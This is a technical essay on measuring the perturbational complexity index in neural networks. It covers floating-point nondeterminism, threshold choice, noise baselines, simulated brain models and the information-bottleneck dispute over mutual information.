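Different hardware adds to the variation. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same seven float32 matrix multiplications on three GPU models with the manufacturer's standard routines, and none gave identical results on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, the largest differences were between 0.00000027 and 0.0000049 of the output's scale. With routines that fix the order of every addition, all three GPUs agreed exactly.

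In some models, variation can also come from routing, not just rounding. These models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many alternative blocks of units. *DiFR* (2025) notes that the choice of block can depend on which other requests are in the batch, because each block has limited capacity. A token sent to a different block may get quite different activations, and higher numerical precision would not prevent this.

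So the premise holds when both runs of a pair use the same hardware, software, number format and batch, which an experimenter can arrange. Thinking Machines Lab points out that with some routines the result also depends on a request's position in the batch, so the pulsed and unpulsed copies can differ for that reason even when they run side by side in one batch. A simple check is to set the pulse to zero. If the paired difference is not exactly 0 everywhere, the two runs differ in something besides the pulse. With a threshold of 0, even a rounding difference would put ones in layers and tokens that the pulse cannot reach.

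The text must also be the same in both runs. If the model generates its own continuation, a pulse that changes one token gives the two runs different inputs after that token. The paired difference then mixes the effect of the pulse with the effect of the different text, and if one text is longer, some positions have no counterpart.

### Rounding error as a baseline

Batching makes activations vary slightly, so an experimenter could in principle run the unperturbed network at many batch sizes, measure each unit's standard deviation, and apply the procedure used for brain recordings unchanged. The standard deviation would no longer be 0, and the experimenter would not need to add artificial noise.

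*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured this spread and found that, in bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved a model's activations by about 0.5% to 1.3% of their overall size. The errors behaved like independent draws. Activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were all about equally far from one another in every one of 224 comparisons outside float32. If batch size pushed activations steadily in one direction, the difference between 4 and 16 would be about as large as the other two differences combined. A bootstrap needs independent draws, but each batch size supplies only one, since repeating it gives the same numbers.

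The problem is that the size of the spread depends on numerical precision. Changing the batch size moved the activations of two models 7.8 and 7.7 times less in float16 than in bfloat16. This nearly matches the difference in rounding error, which is 8 times smaller in float16 because it has three more binary digits of precision. In float32, the same two models showed no variation with batch size when reading a prompt on one type of GPU. A response that changed activations by 1% would therefore exceed the baseline threshold in float16 but not in bfloat16, and in float32 the spread would be zero, so calculating the threshold would again mean dividing by zero. Installing the routines from Thinking Machines Lab would also eliminate the spread, without changing the model's weights.

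However, rounding errors pass through the network's weights like any other disturbance, so a sensitive unit should vary more than an insensitive one, and that difference is a property of the network. *TTrace* (2025) found that errors accumulate differently in different parts of a transformer, depending on how strongly each part responds to small changes in its input. But it also found that the relative errors stay within a small multiple of the number format's precision. The pattern across units may therefore reflect the network to some extent, while the overall level, which sets the threshold, comes mostly from the number format.

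Even the pattern of the variation comes partly from outside the network. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) compared single and batched multiplications in 10,000 trials, using random matrices rather than trained weights, and found that errors were correlated between outputs, more strongly in float16 than in bfloat16. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) suggests that an attacker could use such variation to work out a provider's hardware, batch size or workload. If so, a threshold based on the variation would also depend on those conditions, and a model's complexity score might change with the number of other people using the server.

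Amplifiers and electrodes contribute some of the background activity in a brain recording, but much of it comes from the same tissue that responds to the pulse, and it changes when the person falls asleep. Rounding error changes when someone moves the model to another machine, so it would be a poor substitute for background activity even if it were large enough to be convenient.

Rounding is more useful as a lower limit. *Factorized Context Attention*, for example, treats differences of up to three questions out of 225 as a noise floor when comparing methods. For PCI, the floor matters most in choosing the strength of the pulse. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) added tiny disturbances to the input of two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, in float32. Rounding removed most small increases in the disturbance before they could spread,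 but occasionally one grew through the layers and the final activations jumped. In Llama, the largest disturbance that left the output exactly unchanged was around 10⁻¹⁰ in every direction they tried, although the network's sensitivity to those directions ranged from nearly zero to over 600. At a disturbance of 0.1, the response did depend on direction, roughly as one would expect from the network's weights.

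A pulse near the lower end of this range would give a perfectly repeatable paired difference that reveals almost nothing about what the network learned. With a threshold of 0, rounding could make the matrix empty at one pulse strength and nearly full at a slightly greater one. The pulse therefore has to be well above that range for the choice of threshold to be meaningful.

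## How the threshold changes the complexity score

Suppose the pulse is strong enough that rounding doesn't matter, and the experimenter can set the threshold anywhere. Raising the threshold turns some ones in the binary response matrix into zeros, and never the reverse. This lowers the active fraction and so changes the source entropy H, which depends only on that fraction. It also changes the matrix's Lempel-Ziv count. PCI divides that count by L H / log₂(L), the number of pieces a random string of the same length L and entropy H would have, so the threshold affects both the numerator and the denominator.

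### Four thresholds on one set of responses

Suppose the response amplitudes in a matrix of 100 channels by 100 time steps (L = 10,000) follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). An entry becomes 1 if its absolute value exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold | Active fraction | Source entropy | Pieces in a random string | Score added by each piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.03 | 20 | 0.049 |
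| 0.9 | 37% | 0.95 | 714 | 0.0014 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 0.79 | 593 | 0.0017 |
| 0.03 | 98% | 0.16 | 123 | 0.0082 |

In the first row, a standard normal variable exceeds 3 in absolute value with probability 0.0027, so about 27 entries are ones. The source entropy is 0.0027 × 8.53 + 0.9973 × 0.0039, or about 0.027 bits. L / log₂(L) is 753, and 753 × 0.027 gives 20 pieces. The entropy is highest at a threshold of 0.67, where half the entries are ones, and falls on both sides.

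If the amplitudes are independent of one another, the ones are scattered at random at every threshold. The count is then close to the value in the fourth column, and the score is close to 1 in all four rows because the normalization corrects for the count varying by a factor of 35. Many studies of resting brain activity leave out H and divide by L / log₂(L) alone, which, as *Interpreting non-random signatures in biomedical signals with Lempel-Ziv complexity* points out, assumes a source entropy of 1. Under that rule, the same random matrices would score about 0.03, 0.95, 0.79 and 0.16, so the score would depend almost entirely on the threshold.

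The last column shows how easily the score of a sparse matrix changes. At a threshold of 3, each extra piece adds 0.049 to the score, so three would be enough to cross the gap between unconscious and awake volunteers in the 2013 data (0.31 to 0.44).

### What dividing by the source entropy leaves in

The source entropy ignores the order of the ones and zeros, so it is the same for an alternating string and an irregular string with the same proportion of ones. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2023), in *Spectrally and temporally resolved estimation of neural signal diversity*, account for order with the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next symbol given all the earlier symbols. Jacob Ziv proved that the Lempel-Ziv count, multiplied by log₂(L) / L, approaches the entropy rate as the string's length L grows.

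For a long string, PCI is approximately the entropy rate divided by the source entropy. This ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty that remains after accounting for the order of the symbols.

Montoya, Cifre and colleagues (2026), in *EEG Lempel-Ziv Complexity vis-à-vis Autocorrelation Function*, show how much the order of symbols alone can change the score. They generated binary strings in which each symbol repeats the previous one with probability (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between each symbol and the next). Ones and zeros are equally common on average at every ρ, so the source entropy is always 1 and the active fraction cannot explain changes in the score. The entropy rate equals the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability (1 − ρ)/2, which is the probability that the symbol changes. As ρ rises from 0.6 to 0.95, this probability falls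 from 20% to 2.5% and the entropy rate falls from 0.72 to 0.17. The measured complexity fell steadily over this range, as the formula predicts.

They found the same relationship in EEG. In 1,632 single trials from 51 people looking at pictures of happy faces, trials with higher autocorrelation between neighbouring samples had lower complexity, both before and after the picture appeared. In a second recording, from one person, closing the eyes raised the autocorrelation and lowered the complexity. The first result is a little less striking because the researchers had filtered the signal to a narrow band of 8 to 13 hertz, which makes any signal smooth. They also binarized at the median throughout, so they did not test how the relationship changes with the threshold. They conclude that the two measures are not equivalent, since a single autocorrelation coefficient leaves out higher-order patterns,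 but that researchers should check the autocorrelation before interpreting a change in complexity.

*TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* found that psilocybin raised the Lempel-Ziv complexity of resting EEG at many electrodes. The researchers then divided each score by that of a phase-shuffled copy of the signal, which has the same power at every frequency and so the same autocorrelation. After this correction, the effect was weaker and appeared at only a few scattered electrodes.

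The string used to compute PCI runs down each column of the matrix, so neighbouring symbols belong to adjacent channels at the same moment. Casali and colleagues (2013) sort the rows by total significant activity, which tends to group the ones in each column together. Units in a network layer have no natural order, so an experimenter has to choose one. If the experimenter sorts them the same way, the threshold also affects the order of the rows, because it determines how much of each unit's activity counts as significant.

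*Comment on 'Interpretation of the Lempel-Ziv Complexity Measure'* (2013) lists the sampling period and the length of the series, along with the threshold, as factors that affect the measure. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running total it receives from the layer below, so the paired differences at consecutive layers tend to look alike. Recording every layer will probably give a more repetitive matrix, and a lower score, than recording every fourth layer.

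### How much binarizing distorts

A threshold reduces each amplitude to 0 or 1. Mediano and colleagues object that this loses information and introduces artificial non-linearities. *Neural complexity is a common denominator of human consciousness* notes that the usual practice of binarizing EEG at its mean or median may also bias the result toward slow components of the signal. A large slow wave determines which side of the threshold the signal is on, and small fast fluctuations on top of it rarely cross. The equivalent in a network would be a unit that the pulse shifts by a constant amount well above the threshold. The unit gets a 1 at every time step, and any variation on top of the shift disappears from the matrix.

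In practice the distortion from thresholding can be modest. Mediano and colleagues developed a measure that estimates the entropy rate from the continuous signal, without a threshold, and compared it with Lempel-Ziv complexity on three sets of spontaneous recordings: 15 people given LSD or a placebo, 9 people asleep or awake, and 4 macaques anaesthetized or awake. Both measures moved in the same direction in every comparison. The journal's editors judged the evidence for the new measure's superiority incomplete, but only the agreement matters here, and it suggests that binarizing does not create the difference between these states.

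*Entropy measures as indicators of connectivity paths in the human brain* (2025) used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen, to score brain regions by how far each region's complexity lay above or below a trend line. Changing the threshold from the mean to the median barely changed the pattern of scores, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.93 depending on the task.

This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The mean and median of a signal are usually close, and thresholding at either puts the active fraction near a half, where the source entropy is almost flat (it is still 0.95 when only 37% of entries are ones). Resting-state studies set the threshold from the signal's own amplitude, so their active fraction rarely leaves this range, but an evoked-response threshold can put it anywhere between 0 and 1.

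### Where the normalization breaks down

A string of 10,000 entries that are all ones except for a single 0 in the middle is about as simple as a pattern with both symbols can be, but it gets a high complexity score. It divides into three pieces, which are the initial 1, the run from the next 1 through the 0, and the remaining ones. The active fraction is 0.9999 and the source entropy is 0.00147, so the formula gives only 1.1 as the expected number of pieces in a random string. The score is 3 / 1.1, or about 2.7, which is four times the highest score of any healthy, awake person in the 2013 study.

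The formula fails here because any string with both a 0 and a 1 has at least two pieces, while the expected number of pieces falls towards zero as the entropy does. Every matrix of this size with a single odd entry scores at least 1.8. Swapping ones and zeros doesn't change the score, so a network scores the same 2.7 if only one unit passes a very high threshold, at only one time step. With a threshold of 0, a network also scores 2.7 if the paired difference is exactly 0 for one unit at one time step and non-zero everywhere else.

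The problem shrinks slowly as the number of odd entries grows. In the next table, the 10,000 entries contain one unbroken run of ones in the middle, and only the run's length varies.

| Ones in the run | Active fraction | Source entropy | Pieces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0015 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 4 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.081 | 4 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 1 | 4 | 0.005 |

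A run of ten ones, which is about as simple as a response can be, scores within the range of awake adults. The second row is more likely to mislead, because most researchers wouldn't look for a mistake behind a score of 0.47 as they would with 2.7.

The psilocybin researchers' floor of 0.08 on the source entropy excludes the first two rows and sits just below the third. It also excludes matrices that are more than about 99% ones, which matter more for networks than for brains. In the earlier table of normal amplitudes, it would reject the threshold of 3 and accept the other three. The score is reliable when a random string of the same length and density would have many more pieces than the handful that any simple pattern needs. An experimenter can estimate the random string's number of pieces as L H / log₂(L), and a score is suspect if this is only a few dozen. A longer string reaches a safe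 number at a lower entropy, so a floor of 0.08 suits only recordings of a certain size.

Milder errors remain even at moderate densities. *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (2013) shows that non-random strings built by a rule can have more pieces than a random string of the same length. Scores normalized against a random string therefore have no fixed upper limit, and values above 1 occur in practical measurements. The paper proposes dividing by the piece count of the constructed strings instead.

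Sources differ on how long a sequence needs to be. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) describes the Lempel-Ziv estimate as quite efficient even for relatively short sequences, though some error is unavoidable at finite length. Montoya and colleagues describe the convergence as very slow, and their scores stayed above the theoretical value at every setting they plotted. These descriptions can both be right, because an estimate that is consistently a little too high is good enough for ranking strings of equal length but poor for comparing strings of different lengths.

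Dividing by the count of a shuffled copy avoids the formula. *Neural complexity EEG biomarkers of rapid and post-rapid ketamine effects* did this for each EEG signal. A shuffled copy of a binary response matrix has the same length and the same number of ones, so errors from length and density largely cancel. For the matrix with a single 0, the shuffled copy nearly always has three or four pieces, and the score drops from 2.7 to 1 or 0.75. That is still a high score for a trivial pattern. Shuffling can't do better because a matrix this lopsided doesn't contain enough information to score, and one 0 in a random place is no more complicated than one 0 in the middle.

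### Why larger networks get higher thresholds

The brain procedure takes its threshold from the largest value that baseline activity produces in the matrix. The more entries the matrix has, the larger this maximum tends to be, even if the noise in each channel stays the same.

For independent, normally distributed noise, the probability that a value lies more than t standard deviations from the mean, in either direction, is at most e^(−t²/2). Among N values, the average number beyond t is therefore at most N e^(−t²/2), which equals 1 when t = √(2 ln N). This t grows from 3.7 for a thousand values to 5.3 for a million. The largest deviation is typically somewhat below this t, and a threshold at the 1% level is somewhat above it.

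To see the effect on the active fraction, suppose a network's responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation three times that of the noise, and only the number of recorded entries changes.

| Entries | √(2 ln N) | Threshold at the 1% level | Active fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 6% |

The units in the largest network respond as strongly as those in the smallest, yet fewer than half as many of their responses count as significant. If the 1s in the binarized matrix are scattered at random, the normalization corrects for the difference. It doesn't if strong responses are arranged differently from weak ones, because the larger network's score depends only on its most extreme responses. Scores of networks of different sizes are therefore not comparable by default. One remedy is to record the same number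 of units and time steps from each network, drawn at random several times, which also equalizes the error that depends on string length. Another is to take the maximum separately for each unit, though this produces a few false 1s in a large matrix.

The threshold grows more slowly with the number of units when the noise is correlated, so two networks of the same size can have different thresholds if their noise is correlated to different degrees.

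The significance level matters less than size does. *Emergent complexity and rhythms in evoked and spontaneous dynamics* (2025), which computes PCI for whole-brain computer models, sets the threshold at the 5% level using 500 resamples. The psilocybin researchers used 1%. For 10,000 independent entries, moving from 1% to 5% lowers the threshold from 4.9 to 4.6 and would raise the active fraction in the table from 10% to 13%.

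Whether to count decreases in activity is a less visible choice, but it can matter more. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* also randomizes simulated pre-stimulus activity 500 times and sets its threshold at a percentile of the largest absolute value. It then marks a 1 only where the firing rate after the pulse is above the threshold, so a region that the pulse silences gets a 0. For a response that goes up and down equally often, this rule halves the active fraction. In an artificial network, where the sign of an activation often has no particular meaning, ignoring decreases would be hard to justify.

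### Reading a curve of score against threshold

No single threshold is obviously right for a deterministic network, so an experimenter can compute the score at many thresholds and plot the resulting curve. Two example networks, each with 100 channels, show what to look for. In network A, 50 channels respond with an amplitude of 10 at every time step, and the other 50 respond with either 1 or 0.2, as if by a separate coin toss for each channel and time step. In network B, the first 50 channels respond with either 10 or 2, chosen the same way, and the other 50 always respond with 0.2.

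| Threshold | Network A | Score of A | Network B | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | All zeros | Undefined | All zeros | Undefined |
| 2 to 10 | Half ones, half zeros | Near 0 | Half random, half zeros | 0.62 |
| 1 to 2 | Half ones, half zeros | Near 0 | Half ones, half zeros | Near 0 |
| 0.2 to 1 | Half ones, half random | 0.62 | Half ones, half zeros | Near 0 |
| Below 0.2 | All ones | Undefined | All ones | Undefined |

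The value of 0.62 is for a long recording. The random half contributes one bit per entry and the constant half contributes none, so the entropy rate is 0.5 bits per entry. The active fraction is 25% or 75%, and the source entropy is 0.81 in both cases. Dividing 0.5 by 0.81 gives 0.62.

B looks far more complex than A with a threshold of 5, but far less complex with a threshold of 0.5. Both results are correct, because B's strong responses are varied and its weak ones uniform, while A is the other way round. Which network responds in a more complex way therefore depends on how large a response has to be to count.

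Networks can also change rank because one responds more strongly overall. If network C's responses are all ten times as strong as B's, its curve has the same shape as B's but is shifted to thresholds ten times higher. At a threshold of 50, C scores 0.62 and B has no score. Plotting the score against the active fraction instead of the threshold puts B and C on the same curve. If two curves still cross on that plot, the networks differ in the arrangement of their strong and weak responses.

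Where the curve is flat, the score hardly depends on the threshold. For example, if 100 channels give identical responses with amplitudes that vary at random over time, one channel predicts the other 99, and a long recording scores about 0.01 at every threshold that leaves a reasonable mix of ones and zeros. The score is low because the channels really are identical. The two ends of a curve are unreliable, since the expected number of pieces becomes small there and the score can rise sharply, as it did for the matrix with a single 0. Plotting the curve of a shuffled matrix alongside helps identify these regions. Where the shuffled matrix scores well above 1 under the usual formula, the real matrix's score may be inflated too.

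Varying the stimulus strength in human experiments approximates a threshold sweep, because a stronger pulse with the same threshold resembles the original pulse with a lower threshold, provided that the response grows in proportion. Casali and colleagues varied the field at the cortex between 80 and 160 volts per metre in awake volunteers and found no significant effect of intensity on PCI across 110 measurements. A non-significant result does not prove that PCI stays constant, and these intensities span only a factor of two. In a network, the experimenter can vary the threshold a thousandfold on the same recorded responses with little extra computation.

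An experimenter who is free to choose the threshold can try a hundred and usually find one at which the favoured network scores higher. Choosing the range of active fractions before looking at the scores, for example from 5% to 95%, removes most of the temptation to pick a favourable threshold. If one network scores higher throughout that range, the ranking does not depend on the threshold within it. If the score curves cross inside the range, the experimenter needs an independent reason to care about responses of one size rather than another.

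## Adding noise to the network to create a baseline

If a network has no background activity, the experimenter can add random numbers to its activations. Repeated runs on the same input then differ, so the baseline has a spread and the procedure used on brain recordings no longer divides by zero. But the size of that spread depends on how much noise the experimenter chooses to add.

### The procedure

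The brain threshold carries over almost unchanged.

1. Choose an input, a pulse, the activations that will receive noise, and a noise level σ.
2. Run the network many times without the pulse. In each run, add to every chosen activation an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. These runs are the baseline.
3. Run the network n times with the pulse, with new noise each time, and average the recorded activations.
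4. Apply the brain procedure to this average: rescale it by the baseline mean and standard deviation s, set the threshold by bootstrapping sets of n baseline runs, and binarize.

The baseline needs many more runs than the n pulsed ones, for example 10,000 for 200 pulsed runs. If the numbers were equal, the error in the baseline mean would be as large as the error in the pulsed mean, and the bootstrap would set the threshold too low by a factor of about √2.

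In some ways this baseline is better than the one used in brain recordings, because it does not rely on activity from before the pulse. The baseline for each token comes from the same token position in runs without a pulse. The runs are also independent, and the network has no changes in alertness that could affect the results.

### Where the noise enters

Later layers transform noise added in an earlier one. To first order, a small change δ in the earlier layer's activations changes a later layer's activations by Jδ. J is the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each later unit responds to a small change in each earlier unit. The length |J_i| of row i measures how sensitive later unit i is overall.

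A pulse p shifts unit i by J_i · p. If the experimenter adds the noise in the same layer as the pulse, it gives unit i a standard deviation of σ|J_i|. In a single run, the response measured in baseline standard deviations is therefore

(J_i · p) / (σ|J_i|) = (|p| / σ) cos θ_i

where θ_i is the angle between the pulse and the direction to which unit i is most sensitive. The unit's overall sensitivity cancels, because any layer that amplifies or damps the pulse does the same to the noise.

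If the experimenter instead adds noise only to the recorded values, after the network has run, the length of a unit's weight row no longer cancels. Suppose the pulse has length 10σ and makes the same angle with the weight rows of two units in the next layer (cos θ = 0.5). If unit A's row has length 2 and unit B's has length 0.02, the pulse shifts A by 10σ and B by 0.1σ.

| Where the noise enters | Response of A | Response of B |
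|---|---|---|
| The pulsed layer only | 5 | 5 |
| The pulsed layer and the next one | 4.5 | 0.1 |
| The recorded values only | 10 | 0.1 |

Responses are in units of the baseline standard deviation. With noise only in the pulsed layer, A and B respond equally. In the other two rows, B's response can't be distinguished from the background noise. None of these placements is wrong, but they give different binary matrices for the same network and pulse.

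Adding noise in every layer also makes the threshold depend on depth, because noise added to a transformer's running total of layer outputs stays there. If the layers did nothing else with it, independent noise of standard deviation σ from each of 12 layers would add up to a standard deviation of √12 σ, or about 3.5σ. A response of constant size could then pass the threshold in an early layer and fail in a late one.

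The first-order formula works only for small disturbances. A ReLU unit whose weighted sum is −0.5 outputs 0. A pulse that raises the sum to −0.3 leaves the output at 0, so the paired difference is exactly 0. If noise with a standard deviation of 1 reaches the sum, the unit's average output is about 0.20 without the pulse and 0.27 with it. Averaging over more noise samples doesn't remove this response, which is absent in the original network.

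The experimenter also has to decide whether to draw fresh noise at every time step. Consider a recurrent unit that keeps 90% of its previous value at each step. With fresh noise every step, the standard deviation of its activation settles at about 2.3σ. If the experimenter instead draws one value per run and adds it at every step, the standard deviation approaches 10σ, because the additions never cancel. The threshold for that unit is more than four times as high for the same σ.

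A single σ for the whole network would be too large for some units and too small for others, since their ordinary ranges differ. It would also make the score depend on the arbitrary scale of each unit's weights. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged, but the same noise on that unit now has a tenth of the effect on later units. Scaling the noise to each unit's ordinary range removes this problem, though the experimenter must measure that range over some set of inputs.

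### The number of runs

Averaging n runs reduces the spread of the noise by √n. In the units of the activation, the threshold on the mean response is

c s / √n

where s is the unit's baseline standard deviation and c is about 4.9 for 10,000 independent entries at the 1% level. For a unit with s = 0.1, the threshold falls like this:

| Runs with the pulse | Smallest mean response marked 1 |
|---|---|
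| 1 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.049 |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00049 |

The paired difference of 0.0007 from the earlier example would fall below the threshold with 10,000 runs and exceed it with about 490,000. At 1,000 runs a second, a small network would finish 490,000 runs in about eight minutes. With unlimited runs, the threshold is effectively 0 again.

For small noise, the noise level σ and the number of runs n affect the threshold only through σ/√n. A noise level of 0.1 with 100 runs gives the same threshold as a noise level of 0.01 with one run, so reporting σ without n does not specify the threshold.

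In living tissue, the effect has been small over the range that researchers tried. *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity* computed a version of PCI for nine slices of cortex using different numbers of stimuli. The mean score was 0.092 with 15 stimuli, 0.083 with 30, 0.085 with 60 and 0.084 with 100. The scores at 60 and 100 were significantly lower than at 15, and the researchers used 40 stimuli for the rest of the study. If averaging worked as in the formula, the threshold fell by a factor of 2.6 between 15 and 100 stimuli, while the score fell by only 9%. This suggests that the effect matters little in slices, but someone studying a network can easily lower the threshold a thousandfold, which is far outside the range tested.

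One way to stop the threshold from shrinking is to binarize each pulsed run separately, against the spread of single baseline runs. The threshold then stays near c s however many runs there are, and extra runs only make the estimate of it more precise. But every matrix contains the noise as well as the response. Where a response is close to the threshold, the noise determines whether the entry is 1 or 0. These random entries add patterns to the Lempel-Ziv count, so part of the score comes from the added noise.

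If the noise is small and enters with the pulse, s is σ|J_i|, so the experimenter can calculate each unit's threshold from the Jacobian without sampling any noise. The threshold is then proportional to the unit's sensitivity, and running noisy trials is a slower way to set it.

### Significance when the effect is already known

The same problem arises in computer simulations in other fields. *Increased seminal root number associated with domestication improves nitrogen and phosphorus acquisition* simulated maize roots with a model that included random elements, but did not test the results for significance. This was partly because the number of simulated plants is arbitrary, so a modeller can make a trivial difference significant by running more, and partly because modellers already know the null hypothesis is false when they have built the difference into the model. The study used at least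 six replicates per treatment and, where the figures allowed, plotted the raw results beside the random variation.

White, Rassweiler and colleagues argue against significance tests in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*. In *Analysing Simulation Results Statistically*, Troitzsch argues that in the social sciences the size of an effect matters much more than its existence. *When is Enough Enough?* proposes a point at which to stop adding replicates, which would at least keep modellers from choosing the number after seeing the results.

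The objection about the null hypothesis applies fully to a deterministic network, where the paired difference already gives the exact effect of the pulse. Even after adding noise, the experimenter could recover nearly the same answer. A computer generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a pulsed and an unpulsed run that share a seed receive the same noise. Subtracting one run from the other then cancels the noise (to first order) and leaves only the effect of the pulse. The noise baseline works only if the experimenter gives the two runs different noise, which discards information the experimenter could have kept.

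A significance test can still answer the narrower question of whether someone who saw the activations from n runs only through noise of size σ could tell that the pulse had happened. This is useful if the network really operates with such noise, or if σ represents a limit on the differences the network can use. Otherwise, "significant" only means that the response is larger than a cut-off set by σ and n.

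### Simulated brains

Computer models of the brain are the closest precedent, since they are also digital and get their variation from added noise. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* describes TVB-AdEx, a model that divides the cortex into 68 regions and connects them according to a scan of a human brain's nerve tracts. Each region has equations for the average firing rates of its excitatory and inhibitory neurons. The excitatory neurons receive a randomly fluctuating input, the "drive", which represents small spontaneous currents at synapses.

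The researchers varied the strength of adaptation, a current that makes neurons fire less after they have been active. With no adaptation, the model's activity resembled waking. At 60 picoamperes, it alternated between activity and near silence, as in deep sleep. They stimulated the right premotor cortex for 50 milliseconds at random moments, with different noise each time, and computed PCI from the 300 milliseconds before and after the start of each pulse.

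They processed trials in groups of 20, set the threshold for each group from the 500 randomizations described earlier, and then binarized each trial separately. PCI was generally higher in the wake-like states and dropped sharply between 40 and 60 pA. It differed significantly across adaptation levels for pulses a tenth the size of the drive, about equal to it, and ten times as large. The difference between wake-like and sleep-like states was clearest for the weaker pulses. Changing the pulse a hundredfold against fixed noise is a rough test of how much the noise level matters, and the difference between the states persisted across that range.

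The absolute scores are harder to interpret. According to the paper, the randomization moved values between time bins. Shuffling doesn't change the largest value, which sets the threshold, so all 500 shuffles would give the same maximum unless the researchers averaged the 20 trials first. If they did, they compared single trials with a threshold meant for averages. If trials were independent, that threshold would be about 4.5 times too low for the noise in one trial. Many of the 1s in the binarized data would then be background activity. The published formula also divides the Lempel-Ziv count by the source entropy alone, without correcting for length, so the human cut-off of 0.31 doesn't apply. This omission can't affect the comparison between states because all the analysis windows have the same length.

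In a second study, *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) simulated 84 brain regions, each able to switch between a high-firing and a low-firing state. They varied the intensity of the noise and the strength of the connections between regions, stimulated one region at a time and recorded the whole network for ten seconds. They marked a region as active when its firing rate passed 0.7. They chose this threshold by inspecting the plots for a value that separated the two states, rather than deriving it from the noise.

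To account for the noise, they repeated each stimulated run with the same seed but without the stimulus, then divided the stimulated run's complexity score by the unstimulated run's. A ratio of 1 means that the stimulus left the complexity unchanged. The ratio reached about 5 when the coupling was near 0.55 and stayed close to 1 far from that value. With weak coupling, the regions behaved almost independently and followed the noise. With strong coupling, most regions stayed in the high-firing state and the stimulus could not move them out of it.

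Here too, the reported score depends on the number of runs, because it is the maximum over 17 stimulated regions and a set of trials. Each region had 140 trials near the peak and 6 elsewhere, for a total of 2,380 runs near the peak and 102 elsewhere, and a maximum over more runs is larger on average. If the ratios were normally distributed with the same mean and spread everywhere, the maximum would lie about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean near the peak and 2.5 elsewhere. Some of the peak may therefore come from the extra trials. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because a measure of how much the unstimulated network's connections reorganized over time peaked in nearly the same place, and that measure involves no such maximum.

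Noise also blurred the differences between regimes. At moderate noise, the number of distinct activity patterns in the unstimulated model jumped as the coupling passed its critical value. As noise increased, the jump moved to weaker coupling, and at high noise it disappeared. Similarly, a score measured after adding noise to a trained network may reflect the noise more than the network.

In both of these models, noise is part of the system. The modellers included it to represent something in real brains, and the models' behaviour depends on it. In TVB-AdEx, for instance, noise moves a silent region back into activity during simulated sleep, so removing it would give a different model. With a trained network, adding noise gives a different model, because people use the network without it.

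### How the same problem arose with mutual information

Machine-learning researchers ran into this difficulty some years before anyone computed PCI for networks, when they wanted to measure the mutual information between a network's input and one of its layers. This is the number of bits the layer's activations reveal about the input. An influential 2017 paper reported that this quantity rises and then falls during training, and proposed that the fall, called compression, explains why trained networks work well on new data.

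In a deterministic network, though, the mutual information is generally infinite if the inputs are continuous, because the activations can preserve the input to arbitrary precision. If there is a fixed set of inputs and each one produces its own activations, the mutual information is constant. With the 4,096 inputs of the 2017 experiment, it would be 12 bits before, during and after training. To get a number that changed, the researchers sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1.

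Saxe, Dapello and Kolchinsky (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, repeated the experiment and found compression with tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. When they replaced tanh with ReLU and used 100 bins up to the largest observed activation, the compression disappeared. They explained that a large weight pushes most tanh outputs into the two end bins, where they become indistinguishable. Binning is roughly equivalent to adding noise after the activation, and they called both "somewhat arbitrary" because neither is part of the network's operation. They also described a family of networks that all give the same output for any given input but have different mutual information once noise is added. The journal version attributes the earlier claims to assumptions made to get a finite value for mutual information.

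Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, made noise part of the network. They added independent normal noise to the output of every hidden unit during both training and measurement, so the mutual information described the network as it actually operated. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with earlier studies, which used noise or binning only for measurement. In these noisy networks, Goldfeld and colleagues traced compression to clustering, in which inputs of the same class come to produce nearly the same activations.

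The noise level could still reverse the result. In their smallest example, a single tanh unit learned to separate three inputs of one class from one input of another. With little noise, the mutual information rose and then dropped twice, as the three inputs merged one after another. With more noise, the three were indistinguishable from the beginning, so the mutual information only rose. The unit learned the same thing in both cases. A larger tanh network showed very little compression under strong noise, even though the clusters still formed.

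Later work continued to examine the choice of scale. In *Information Bottleneck*, Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2022) confirmed that different binning methods could support or contradict the original claims. They also objected that noisy networks are qualitatively different from the deterministic ones used in practice. *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), however, considers noisy networks a good proxy for deterministic ones in both performance and learned representations.

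Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks whose activations could take only 256 values in each layer, so they could compute the mutual information exactly, without adding noise or choosing bins. They found compression in the output layer in every experiment, in the last hidden layer with tanh, and in no hidden layer with ReLU. Each side of the dispute had been partly right. Lorenzen and colleagues could settle it for these networks because they measured at the scale the networks used when computing, so no one had to choose a scale afterwards.

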